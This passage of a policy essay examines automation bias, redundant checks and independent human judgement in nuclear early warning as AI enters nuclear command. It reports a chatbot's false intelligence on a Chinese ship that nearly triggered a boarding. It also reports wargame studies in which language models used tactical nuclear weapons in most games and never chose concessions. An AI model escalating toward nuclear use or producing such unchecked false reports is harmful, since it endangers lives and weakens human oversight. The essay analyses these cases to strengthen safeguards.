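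Safeguards can also interact in unforeseen ways, as Perrow warned in *Normal Accidents*. The June 1980 alarms began with a safeguard, the filler message NORAD sent to test the lines. The MIT safety engineer Nancy Leveson gives another example, from a fictional missile interceptor system based on the real American one. A computer tells a launch station to prepare to fire, then finds that the target is friendly and sends a second command to cancel the first. The two commands travel on different channels, so if the first is delayed, it can arrive after the second and leave the station ready to fire.

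Norman's example of careless checking is NASA's Genesis spacecraft, which crashed in 2004, apparently because someone had installed switches upside down. More than 100 people had reviewed it. He suspects fewer reviewers would have done better, though one crash can't show that.

Bunn (2004), in *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, tested how much Sagan's conclusion depends on his numbers. In Sagan's model of shirking, a lone guard is 75 per cent effective, and each additional guard lowers everyone's effectiveness by 15 percentage points. Two guards together reach 84 per cent, three do slightly worse, and six are useless. Bunn instead had each additional guard lower everyone's effectiveness by 15 per cent of its current value. Combined effectiveness then peaks at about 92 per cent with five guards and declines slowly. With a 5 per cent reduction, it approaches 100 per cent. Bunn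 pointed out that nobody had published data on which version is right.

Shirking alone would have to be severe to make three warning posts worse than one. If a lone officer misses one false alarm in ten, three independent officers do better unless each starts missing more than 46 per cent. The danger is greater if they all relax because they trust the same software, since they would then tend to miss the same false alarms.

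Bolder operation may matter more, because it can change how leaders use the whole system. In 1986, managers approved launching the space shuttle *Challenger* in cold weather partly because each joint had a second rubber seal in case the first failed. The first seal's failure led the second to fail, and the shuttle broke up. A government that trusts its layers of checks might similarly rely more on launch on warning, which would make a single missed alarm more dangerous.

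### Can organisations do better than this?

Other researchers are more hopeful. Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and their colleagues studied organisations that do dangerous work with few accidents, such as air traffic control and aircraft carriers, which they called high-reliability organisations. On the carriers, at least three people control the setting of the gear that stops a landing plane. The researchers credited the low number of accidents to such duplication, along with expertise, attention to small problems and a habit of learning from them. In a passage quoted in Understanding Society's *High reliability organizations* (2019), Sagan fairly describes them as accepting that people aren't perfectly rational but believing that a well-designed organisation can make up for their failings.

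*Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (Leveson, Dulac and colleagues, 2009) criticises both Perrow and the high-reliability researchers. Perrow classed nuclear weapons and early warning among the systems most prone to accidents, yet no nuclear weapon had detonated by accident. The high-reliability researchers chose organisations with good records, so they could not show that the practices they observed had caused the safety. They also studied aircraft carriers in peacetime, when the system was loosely coupled because a captain could delay or divert flights. Redundancy works well in such systems against random faults in single parts, but it does not protect against design mistakes.

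Leveson and colleagues also explain that even the most junior sailor may call off a carrier landing because the plane can nearly always circle safely and try again. An officer who rejects a missile warning has no safe option, because the attack may be real. A country with submarines at sea comes closer to having one, since they could still retaliate after an attack.

American warning posts in 1980 had some of the features that the optimistic researchers admired, including experienced crews and several command posts with their own data. But NORAD had kept no records of its computer errors, which made it harder to learn from them. The organisations in the studies also used stable technology and knew almost everything about how it worked. A duty officer whose warning software changes each time it is retrained would have neither advantage, so the success of aircraft carriers is better evidence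 for the old command chain than for an automated one.

The historical record does not settle the dispute. Leveson and colleagues note that readers can take Sagan's collection of nuclear near misses as proof of luck or of good defences. *Sagan on the always/never dilemma with nuclear weapons* quotes his conclusion that the American military had managed its weapons less successfully than people knew but more successfully than they should have expected. Bourrier (2011) argues that each theory fits far fewer cases than its users assume.

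### Why estimates of accidental war differ

To estimate the yearly chance of an accidental nuclear war, an analyst might multiply the number of serious false alarms per year by the chance that every check fails to catch a given alarm and the chance that the leader then orders a launch. With one alarm a year, a leader who would launch one time in ten, and three independent checks that each miss one alarm in ten, the chance is one in 10,000 a year. If a fifth of the checks' failures are shared, the chance is about one in 490, so changing this one assumption raises the estimate about twentyfold.

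No public source gives reliable values for the miss rate at each post, the fraction of shared failures or the leader's response in a real command chain, and any of these might change in a crisis. Nobody can observe how often the checks would block a warning of a real nuclear missile attack, because no such attack has ever happened.

The historical record sets only loose upper limits on the chance that an alarm gets through the checks, and those limits depend on what the analyst counts. None of the four American threat assessment conferences in the eighteen months to June 1980 went any further. If each had had a 53 per cent chance of getting through, there would still have been about a 5 per cent chance that all four were stopped, so the upper limit is 53 per cent at 95 per cent confidence. Counting the 147 possibly threatening detections from the same period instead lowers the limit to about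 2 per cent. Neither figure accounts for those months being calmer than a crisis like that of October 1962.

Leveson (2019), in *An Engineering Perspective on Avoiding Inadvertent Nuclear War*, objects to estimating a system's risk by combining the failure rates of its parts. This method works only if each part behaves the same way in the system as it does alone, without feedback or other indirect effects. She argues that software and people don't fail at random as worn-out components do, and that accidents can happen even when every part does what its designers specified. She would keep AI out of nuclear command altogether because she thinks engineers cannot show that it is trustworthy enough.

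Her objection also applies to the beta-factor model, which can show how strongly an estimate depends on assuming independence but can't give the true risk. In June 1980 only one chip failed, but officers spread its effects by following their procedures.

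## Do people catch machine errors, and would machines catch human ones?

How often warning officers accept a machine's mistakes is not public, so any estimate has to rely on experiments and accidents. Experiments give exact rates, but for easy tasks with nothing at stake. Accidents involve real crews and weapons, but there are few of them, and each has several causes.

### How often people take bad advice

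Michael Horowitz, who also worked on the survey experiments about automated nuclear threats, studied automation bias with Lauren Kahn in 2022. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) describes their experiment, in which about 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, Russia and China, judged from the shape of a plane's wings and tail whether it belonged to their own side or an enemy. After five practice rounds, participants completed ten timed rounds, with seven or ten seconds to look at a partly hidden plane. In most rounds, an adviser then gave an opinion, and participants could change their answer. The adviser was either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and participants read that it was either thoroughly tested or still in training. Its advice was right or wrong at random.

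People changed their answers in 23 per cent of the rounds with advice. When the adviser was an AI, the rate varied with their knowledge of AI. It was about 20 per cent for those with the least background, 25 per cent for those with a little more, and 16 per cent for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn see this as a case of the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overrate their understanding of it. But only 25 participants answered both factual questions about AI correctly, so the study can't show much about experts. Changing an answer was often the right choice, because the adviser was often right.

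Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, repeated the experiment in May 2025 with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who were also 25 or younger and had been to university. The best test of automation bias came in the five easier rounds, where participants could see enough of the plane to check the advice. When the AI was wrong in these rounds, the cadets switched to its answer about 8 per cent of the time and the civilians about 18 per cent, after adjusting for age, sex, practice scores, and attitudes to and knowledge of AI. The cadets also changed their answers nearly twice as often for a thoroughly tested adviser as for one in training, while the civilians hardly distinguished between the two.

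Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45 per cent of trials, and conclude that people are more likely to dismiss good advice than to follow bad. This figure seems to have a problem. The cadets did 1,180 easier rounds, and an AI gave advice in four of the nine versions of a round, so they should have received AI advice in about 524 rounds. Kahn and colleagues count 516 and describe them as rounds in which the AI contradicted the participant, but the total is so close to 524 that it probably includes rounds in which the AI agreed. A cadet who identified the plane correctly, saw that the AI agreed and kept the same answer would then count as having rejected good advice. If so, in most of the trials that make up the 45 per cent, participants had no reason to change their answers.

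The same problem makes the figures for bad advice too low, because some participants were already wrong and so could not switch to the wrong answer. If the cadets were right at first as often as in the practice rounds (77 per cent), about 11 per cent of those who were right switched to the AI's wrong answer. The same calculation gives 35 per cent for the civilians. But they had scored only 52 per cent in practice, barely better than guessing, and someone who is guessing has good reason to take advice.

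The cadets' result is encouraging, but a warning centre would be a harder test. The AI in the experiment was wrong about half the time, while a real warning system would nearly always be right. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review which found that people make more of these mistakes when automation is consistently accurate than when its accuracy varies. The cadets could also look at the plane themselves, which an officer who receives only a combined score cannot do. The experiment also could not measure the opposite mistake, in which people fail to act because the machine raised no alarm. On the other hand, a duty officer usually has more than ten seconds to decide and can ask colleagues.

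### Crews that fired on their own side

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot air defence batteries shot down two friendly jets in separate accidents, killing both crew members of a British Tornado and the pilot of a US Navy F/A-18. Horowitz and Kahn describe a series of human and machine failures that began with an error in an automated decision aid. The Patriot units usually relied on the automatic settings, which made it easier for the error to lead to a launch.

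According to the British defence ministry's summary of the Tornado accident, the Patriot system classified the plane as a radar-homing missile. The Patriot crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire in self-defence. Their own communications equipment had not yet arrived from the United States, so they lacked full information about the surrounding airspace. Like SAC's duty officers in June 1980, they had too little other information to check the machine's output against.

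A more recent case shows that noticing a mistake may not be enough. On 22 December 2024 the cruiser USS *Gettysburg* shot down an American F/A-18 over the Red Sea. Both crew members ejected and survived. According to TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*, the ship had misidentified the jet as an anti-ship cruise missile fired by Yemen's Houthi rebels. The Navy's investigation found a long series of problems, so this was not simply a case of people trusting a machine.

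Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* describes how the staff of the carrier strike group learned of the mistake. Their legal officer, whose job did not include stopping an engagement, saw friendly symbols on what others had taken for an enemy missile. Then a voice on the radio said, "Stop shooting at us." The battle watch captain gave no order to cease fire for almost five minutes.

### The Chinese ship

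In the best-documented case of a modern chatbot's error reaching military operations, a false report of nuclear weapons parts on a Chinese ship circulated across the US military during the 2026 war with Iran. The report "immediately set off alarm bells," Lillis and Cohen wrote when they revealed the incident for CNN in September.

Schuler (2026), in *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports*, relays CNN's account that an analyst at Special Operations Command asked a chatbot about intelligence related to the ship's manifest. The chatbot combined public information with classified intercepts and misidentified the cargo. With more help from AI, the analyst wrote up this mistaken answer in the usual format for intelligence reports, which apparently made it look like any other report.

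Military aircraft were in the air and armed personnel were preparing to board the ship when officials found the error. Geo News' *AI-generated false intelligence nearly triggered US operation against Chinese ship* (2026) puts the discovery shortly before the planned operation. Officials looked more closely at the underlying intelligence and saw that the chatbot had got the cargo wrong. Schuler and The Straits Times both call them only "officials", and neither explains what made them look again or whether checking the report was part of their job. This information is apparently not public.

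The whole account depends on four anonymous sources. One of them called the report "entirely false" and said it had "almost started a war", but CNN could not establish what the ship was carrying. The Pentagon did not respond to CNN's request for comment.

People did catch this machine error, but only after several others had missed it. The analyst accepted the chatbot's answer, and commanders prepared an operation based on the report. Officials stopped it by going back to the original intelligence. They had time because a cargo ship is slow and a boarding party takes a while to get ready. In a missile attack, the president would already have been briefed by the time forces were this close to acting.

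The military also has no single standard for verifying AI-produced information, according to CNN's reporting, and it may not have enough people to check it. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* reports that the military missed a note correctly marking one of those targets as a school. Nobody who read the note got the target taken off the list. Shanahan told the Los Angeles Times that there was no excuse for a command that failed to verify its intelligence. But he also said that targeting had declined as a career during two decades of counterterrorism, and that as early as 2017 he could barely find people to fill the posts.

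### Language models as leaders and advisers

Intelligence analysts already use language models, and researchers have begun to test how such models behave in simulated nuclear crises. *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026), a study from King's College London, had OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games. Each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's next move, announced its intended action and then chose an action, which could differ from the one announced. The options ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war.

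Claude used tactical nuclear weapons in 86 per cent of its games, Gemini in 79 per cent and GPT-5.2 in 64 per cent. All-out nuclear war was much rarer. Gemini chose it once, and GPT-5.2 reached it twice because the game occasionally replaced a player's choice with a more violent one, to simulate accidents. No model ever chose any of the eight options that involved concessions, even when it was losing.

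GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17 per cent of its open-ended games but in every game with a deadline. This matters for launch decisions, which always have a deadline. But only some scenarios had deadlines, so Payne could not fully separate the effect of time pressure from that of the scenarios' stories.

*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) found much more restraint. It asked eight models what a government should do in 76 crises, as part of a larger test that produced about 380,000 answers. The options were to avoid escalation, or to threaten or use conventional or nuclear force. Each model recommended using nuclear weapons in under 2 per cent of its answers, although some recommended nuclear threats in about a fifth.

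Part of the difference comes from what the two studies count. Payne's games lasted about 16 turns on average. A model with an independent 2 per cent chance of using nuclear weapons on each turn would use them in about 28 per cent of such games (1 − 0.98¹⁶), which is still far below what Payne found. The rest probably comes from the setting, since Payne's models faced a rival that kept escalating and had a game to win. Claude Sonnet 4.5, a slightly later version of the model that used tactical weapons in most of Payne's games, never recommended nuclear use in Jensen and colleagues' study. A test in one setting is therefore a poor guide to how a model will behave in another.

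The models were also inconsistent. Jensen and colleagues put every question to each model five times, with the options in random order. All five answers agreed for only 43 per cent of the crisis questions. For 24 per cent, a model recommended a nuclear threat or nuclear use in some runs but not in others. A planner who asked only once would not see this variation.

Unlike these two studies, *Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) compared models with people. It used a fictional crisis between the United States and China near Taiwan, in which 214 security experts, in 48 teams, played officials advising the president. In the second half of the game, an American AI weapon misfired and killed members of a Chinese maritime militia. Three OpenAI models simulated whole teams facing the same choices. GPT-3.5 chose 16 of the 21 possible actions about as often as the experts did,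 while GPT-4 matched them on 10 and GPT-4o on 9.

The newer models resembled the experts less, but their advice wasn't necessarily worse. The simulated meetings are more worrying, because a president gets little from advisers who never disagree. Lamparth and colleagues found that the simulated advisers kept up a "farcical harmony", and that telling the model they were all pacifists or all aggressive sociopaths made no significant difference. All three models are now old, and current ones may argue more convincingly, but six advisers played by one model would still share its blind spots.

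These games resemble some kinds of staff work more than others. Lamparth's players advised a president and Jensen's models recommended actions, which is fairly close to drafting strike options. Payne's models had final authority, which no government proposes to give a model. No player in any of the three studies had to judge whether a sensor warning was real, and the software that did this in a warning centre might not be a language model. Jensen and colleagues also acknowledge that their multiple-choice format gave the models no option to ask for more information. Kehler, the former STRATCOM commander, thought an officer who received an unexpected launch order would do that.

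The studies are therefore a reason for caution about letting a language model write the president's list of options, especially if people ask it only once. They provide little evidence either way about AI in missile warning.

### Mistakes that a machine might catch

People also raise false alarms without help from a computer. On 13 January 2018 an officer at Hawaii's emergency management agency sent an alert to phones across the state saying that a ballistic missile was on its way. The Federal Communications Commission investigated and found that a supervisor had started an unannounced drill by playing a recorded message that included the word "exercise" but also "this is not a drill". The officer thought the attack was real, chose the live alert and clicked "yes" when the software asked if he was sure. The agency took 38 minutes to send a correction to phones.

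A program connected to the military's sensors could have blocked the alert, because no sensor had detected a missile. A colleague could have blocked it too, because the other officers on duty understood that it was a drill, but the software let one person send the alert alone. The agency later required two people to send an alert. The alert went to the public and not to the nuclear forces, whose warning officers knew within minutes that there was no missile. The incident is a good argument for a second check, by either a person or a machine.

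A stronger example in favor of automation is the 1988 shootdown of an Iranian airliner by the cruiser USS *Vincennes*, which killed all 290 people aboard the plane. Kahn and colleagues write that the ship's Aegis combat system correctly identified the plane as civilian and that the crew, under extreme stress, rejected the identification. The US Navy's inquiry found that the system's data showed the plane climbing, while crew members reported that it was descending towards them. Better software might have alerted the captain to the contradiction.

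The *Vincennes* crew trusted their machine too little, and the Patriot crews trusted theirs too much. Neither could easily have known this at the time, so telling officers to trust the software, or to be suspicious of it, would prevent one kind of accident and make the other more likely. Officers need some way to find out whether the machine is right in each case.

Supporters of automation also point out that people get tired and defer to their superiors. Software doesn't get tired, and it has no career that could suffer if it contradicts a superior. This is an advantage for a program that compares sensor readings, but less of one for language models, because those that Jensen and colleagues tested often changed their answers for no reason.

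Robert Peters, a nuclear deterrence specialist at the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, is among those who argue that AI can help people assess a possible attack. Officers have a few minutes to compare satellite data, radar tracks and intelligence, and software can do this in seconds. Shanahan replies that AI in nuclear command and the systems around it may give leaders false confidence in the information they receive. Both could be right if officers check software less carefully as it improves.

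The West Point experiment suggests that training and information can limit this false confidence, because the cadets relied less on an adviser that was still in training. But they could do so only because they knew from the instructions how well tested it was. The report on the Chinese ship looked like the work of an ordinary analyst, so the officers who read it apparently had no such warning.

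## How could organisations keep independent human judgement beside the machines?

A label on the report about the Chinese ship could have given readers the kind of warning that the West Point cadets got from their instructions. In *Remarks on Mitigating the Risks of AI Integration into Nuclear Weapons Operations*, Shanahan (2026) warns that AI could shape "what commanders believe to be true". He calls one form of this "epistemic capture" and thinks it more insidious than automation bias. Organisations can respond by changing who is on duty, what those people see first and what they may do if they have doubts.

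### Labels and sealed estimates

If AI enters nearly every system around NC3, as Shanahan expects, a label that reads only "made with AI" will appear on nearly every report and readers will stop noticing it. A more useful label would show which figures or sentences came from software and whether a person had checked them against the original intelligence. An analyst summarising ten such reports would have to spend time copying the labels into the summary.

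Since 2007, American intelligence agencies have had a similar rule for human sources, which requires analysts to cite their sources and describe how reliable they are. Before then, the agencies had relied heavily on an Iraqi informant code-named Curveball, whom almost no American official had met, for evidence of mobile biological weapons laboratories that did not exist.

Labels don't help an officer who sees the machine's answer before she has formed her own. She could instead record her judgement from the sensor readings while the software's assessment is hidden, then send both up the chain. If she puts the chance of an attack at 30 per cent and the software puts it at 90, her superiors know to ask why. She also doesn't have to contradict the machine, because she answered before she knew its result.

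The officer and the software can work at the same time, so the only delay comes from holding the software's answer until the officer has given hers. Holding it for 30 seconds would take a seventh of the 3.5 minutes left in a submarine attack, but less than 3 per cent of the 18.5 minutes left in an attack by land-based missiles.

*To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested having people answer before they see the AI's advice, along with other ways of slowing them down, on volunteers choosing healthier ingredients for meals. These volunteers followed wrong AI advice less often than people who received the advice at once with an explanation, but they disliked the designs that helped most. Kahn and colleagues' cadets also answered before they saw any advice, which may partly explain why they so rarely switched to a wrong answer. No group in that experiment saw the advice first,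 so its results can't show how much the order mattered.

The records would also show how often officers change their minds after seeing the machine's answer. But investigators could use the records against an officer, as they used the logbook against Petrov. An officer who expects that may enter 50 per cent every time.

### A team without the software

If an officer seals an estimate before seeing the AI's output, that one judgement stays independent for a minute or so. A separate team that never sees the output could stay independent throughout an alarm, if it had its own sensor feed, its own line to the command posts and preferably a different commander. Strategic Air Command's duty officers had some of this independence in June 1980, when they could check some of the missiles on their screen against direct sensor data.

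A team that works without the software can be worth having even if it is less accurate than the others. Suppose three posts use software that cuts their misses from one false alarm in ten to one in twenty, but makes half of the remaining misses common to all three. About one false alarm in 40 then gets past all three posts. If one post stops using the software, its officers go back to missing one in ten. The other two both miss a false alarm with probability 0.025 + 0.025², or about 0.0256, and the unaided team misses a tenth of those, so about one false alarm in 390 gets past all three.

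This assumes that the unaided team's mistakes are unrelated to the others' and that its objection is enough to stop the alarm. The team would also be the least accurate of the three, so a headquarters looking for savings would probably close it first.

It is becoming harder to set up a team that works from AI-free data. If a sensor's own processing includes AI, it may have no AI-free feed, and the team would need a different kind of sensor. The team would also have to report before joining any conference call where someone might read out the software's score.

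### Minimum staffing and a post for disagreement

Automation usually reduces staffing, so officers may end up with no colleague to consult unless a rule sets a minimum number of staff. American regulators require a nuclear power station with one working reactor to have at least four licensed operators on each shift, two of them senior.

In the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, the operators misread the state of the reactor and cut back its emergency cooling. Regulators then required plants to have a shift technical advisor, an engineer who stays away from the controls and works out what is going wrong. In 1985 they let plants give this job to a senior operator. Plants that did so still had the expertise, but no longer had someone who had taken no part in the crew's earlier decisions.

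A warning centre could have a similar post for someone who must argue that the alarm is false. Staffing it day and night would take five or six people, because a week has 168 hours and each person works 40, less time for leave and training.

Israel's military intelligence created a devil's advocate unit after Egypt and Syria surprised it in 1973. The unit still existed when Hamas surprised Israel in 2023, so having one does not guarantee that an attack will be foreseen. Experiments also suggest that a dissenter playing a part is less useful than a sincere one. Nemeth, Brown and Rogers (2001), in *Devil's Advocate versus Authentic Dissent*, found that people produced more and better solutions when a colleague sincerely disagreed.

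Because nearly every alarm is false, an officer whose job is to call every alarm false will nearly always be right, but colleagues may soon stop listening. The post would be more useful if the officer had information that the others lacked, such as a list of tests under way, notices of rocket launches and the condition of each sensor. The officer could then look for a specific cause, such as a test scenario, as in November 1979, or a rocket launch, as in Norway in 1995, and could say if they found none.

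### Permission to doubt

In December 1978 a United Airlines jet ran out of fuel near Portland, Oregon, while its captain dealt with a landing gear problem. His two crewmates had mentioned the fuel but had not insisted, and ten people died. Airlines responded with crew resource management, which trains junior crew to challenge the captain and captains to listen. Salas, Burke and colleagues (2001) reviewed 58 studies of this training in *Team Training in the Skies*. Crews generally liked it, learned from it and changed how they behaved, but the evidence was not enough to establish whether it made flying safer.

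Training won't help a missile officer much if hesitating could end his career. American aviation protects people who report their own mistakes. Since 1976 NASA, which does not regulate airlines, has collected confidential reports from pilots and air traffic controllers. The regulator normally waives the penalty for an accidental violation if the person reports it to NASA within ten days. A nuclear version would need someone outside the chain of command to receive the reports.

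During an alarm, officers need the right to ask for a message or a reading to be repeated. STRATCOM could allow each crew one such request and stop the clock in its reliability tests while the crew waits. An enemy might jam the links to cause extra requests, which is a reason to allow only one.

Ankit Panda of the Carnegie Endowment, in a paper included in the Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks* (2026), wants to extend the personnel reliability programme to account for the spread of AI into nuclear command. He points to reports that using AI has changed some people's behaviour. The screening is sensible in principle, but if an officer reports that she no longer trusts the warning software, an engineer should examine the software, and her report should not trigger a review of her fitness for duty.

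### A power to pause

Organisations could also let a named officer who doubted a warning delay the next step for a fixed time. The officer could not start a launch, cancel an order or renew the delay. When the time ran out, the leader would be free to act, and nothing would fire automatically. Many airlines give either pilot a similar power to call off a landing, and a Minuteman crew can delay a launch that has only one vote.

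Whether a pause leaves enough time to decide depends on the attack. In an attack by land-based missiles, a president could wait for the radars to report, around the tenth minute, and still have time to decide before the deadline at about the 23rd. In a submarine attack, a two-minute pause would use more than half of the 3.5 minutes available. A government might therefore allow pauses only for land-based attacks, but the rule would then not cover some false alarms, such as that of 3 June 1980, when the first missiles on SAC's screen appeared to be submarine-launched.

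Pauses also add up. Three officers with two minutes each could delay the chain by six, so they would have to share one.

### Drills with false output

Officers who have never seen the software fail won't expect it to. Airport security has a similar problem because screeners hardly ever see a real bomb. In *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches* (Wolfe and colleagues, 2005), volunteers looked for objects in cluttered images. They missed 7 per cent of the objects when half the images contained one, but 30 per cent when only one image in a hundred did. Many airports use software that inserts a picture of a weapon into the X-ray of a passenger's bag and then tells the screener whether they caught it.

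Warning crews could practise on a mixture of correct and false machine assessments. Instructors would have to count the correct assessments each crew rejected as well as the false ones it caught, because a crew that rejected everything would catch every error. They would also need many trials to estimate how often a crew misses errors. If a crew caught all of 30 planted errors, the upper limit on its miss rate, at 95 per cent confidence, would still be almost 10 per cent. To show with the same confidence that it missed fewer than 1 per cent, it would have to catch about 300 in a row.

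Testing crews by planting false assessments in a live warning system, as airports test screeners with fake threats in X-ray images, would be reckless. In November 1979 a test scenario appeared on the real warning displays, and Hawaii's false missile alert in 2018 began with a drill. Running tests on separate equipment is safer, but crews would know they were in an exercise and would probably be more suspicious than usual. Shanahan considers exercises crucial but insufficient, because no simulation can capture the whole command system in a real crisis.

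### Reviews, risk assessments and firebreaks

Current proposals focus more on reviewing and limiting the technology than on posts and staffing. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* (2026) calls on every nuclear-armed country to hold fail-safe reviews that cover AI. These are periodic, independent examinations of a country's nuclear systems to find ways an accident, a mistake or an unauthorised person could lead to nuclear use.

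Only the United States is known to have held such reviews, according to Berghofer's *Guarding the unthinkable* (2025). One ran from 1990 to 1992, and Congress ordered another in the defence act for 2022. Semi-independent outsiders with access to classified information carried out both. Berghofer identifies one concrete result of the earlier review, which is that the Navy added coded control devices to its Trident submarine missiles in the late 1990s.

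Berghofer assumed in October 2025 that Congress had not yet heard the results of the newer review. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Advancing Nuclear Fail-Safe Reviews* reports that the review ended in 2024 and that Congress received a briefing. The organisation worked with Congress to get the review ordered, so it is more likely to know.

Earlier reviewers could assume that systems mostly behave as designed, that human judgement remains central and that testing is adequate. The Nuclear Threat Initiative warns that AI may undermine all three assumptions. A review could examine officers' roles as well as the software, checking which officers still receive raw data, how often they disagree with the machine and what happens when they do.

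The Federation of American Scientists' *Develop a Risk Assessment Framework for AI Integration into Nuclear Weapons* proposes testing AI systems with operators who are tired, distracted or under pressure. Testers would also attack the software to see how it and its operators behave together. STRATCOM would write the framework jointly with DARPA (the Pentagon's research agency), two Pentagon policy offices and the agency that maintains the warheads. STRATCOM and the Pentagon's AI office would then apply it. STRATCOM would therefore help set the standard, use the software and judge whether it passed, which makes the framework less independent than a fail-safe review.

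A roundtable of more than 60 specialists in February 2026 also wanted the government to evaluate people and software as a team, because models can be very good at some tasks and unexpectedly poor at others. In its report on the meeting, the Federation of American Scientists adds that a tool bought for support work should not be used for more sensitive work until it has been tested, reviewed and authorised again. It calls such barriers firebreaks. They would help prevent the indirect entry of AI that worries Shanahan, if somebody tracks where each tool's output goes.

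The Arms Control Association, the Berkeley Risk and Security Lab and the European Leadership Network have a joint project called Firebreaks, funded by the Carnegie Corporation of New York. The European Leadership Network's *Firebreaks* calls earlier recommendations "tentative and scattershot". The partners plan to draw up specific policies, test them for the American system in table-top exercises, and then ask specialists on other nuclear-armed states whether the policies would work there.

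In his July 2026 speech, Kimball, who heads the Arms Control Association, proposed keeping AI warning tools physically disconnected from launch authority and keeping AI-assisted software out of the selection of nuclear targets. The disconnection would stop a program from launching missiles, but a false assessment could still persuade people to launch them. *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* (Kimball, September 2026) also proposes independent audits and regular reports by military officials on their use of AI.

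The November 2026 issue of *Arms Control Today*, the Arms Control Association's magazine, had two articles on the subject. In *AI and Nuclear Command*, the association looks to international agreements for the safeguards that human control needs. The other, *Mitigating the Risks of AI Integration Into Nuclear Weapons Operations*, has almost the same title as the Firebreaks project.

### Time, secrets and box-ticking

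The Future of Life Institute (2023) argued that missiles arrive so quickly that nobody is likely to have time to verify an AI system's conclusions independently. This is a strong objection to checks that start after the software has produced its result. It is weaker against sealed estimates and an unaided team, because people can do that work while the software is running, and against labels and drills, which organisations can put in place before an alarm.

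Adding posts would mean that more people know how the warning system can fail, and an enemy would value that knowledge. But the extra people would not need the ability to launch weapons, because an officer who argues that an alarm is false needs sensor data and test schedules, not launch codes. A government can also explain some of its safeguards in public. France's defence code, for example, sets out a chain for the security of the weapons that is separate from the chain that carries out orders, and Berghofer thinks publishing this reveals no national secrets.

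Any of these checks can turn into a formality, as when several people failed to notice the nuclear warheads on a bomber in North Dakota in 2007. Officers might copy yesterday's estimate, or the contrary officer might repeat the same doubts every night. Planted errors partly address this because someone who isn't paying attention will miss them. Extra checks can also do harm if they make everyone less careful.

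### What rivals could verify

A satellite can count silos and may spot a convoy of warheads, but it can't show whether an officer wrote down her estimate before looking at the screen. Inspectors could watch a drill, but the host could stage it or change the software after they left. A government would also be reluctant to reveal exactly how long its officers may pause, since an attacker could plan around that limit.

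Perry World House's *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026) makes a somewhat more hopeful case for agreements on AI. Because the technology comes from private companies, some of its standards and testing practices are already public, and governments can refer to them more easily than to secret programmes. The paper also predicts that militaries will adopt AI slowly enough that an agreement would not be out of date within months. Two countries could, for example, agree on how to test a warning team with planted errors without telling each other how their real teams scored.

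Each country can hold its own fail-safe review. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Support for Space Security and Stability* stresses that stronger national safeguards need no negotiation, treaty or verification. A country that fixes a fault in its own warning chain makes a mistaken launch less likely, even if its rivals don't believe it has done so. The Nuclear Threat Initiative and its partners have held workshops on these reviews with officials and experts from China, France, Britain, India and Pakistan. In February 2026 the Grandview Institution, a think tank in Beijing, and four other organisations supported fail-safe measures in a joint statement, the European Leadership Network's *Preventing the Accidental, Mistaken, or Unauthorized Use of a Nuclear Weapon*.

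This reasoning works best for labels, sealed estimates and drills, which hardly slow a response. A power to pause is harder for one government to adopt alone, because a government that plans to launch on warning would give up some of its few minutes to respond without knowing whether its rival had done the same.
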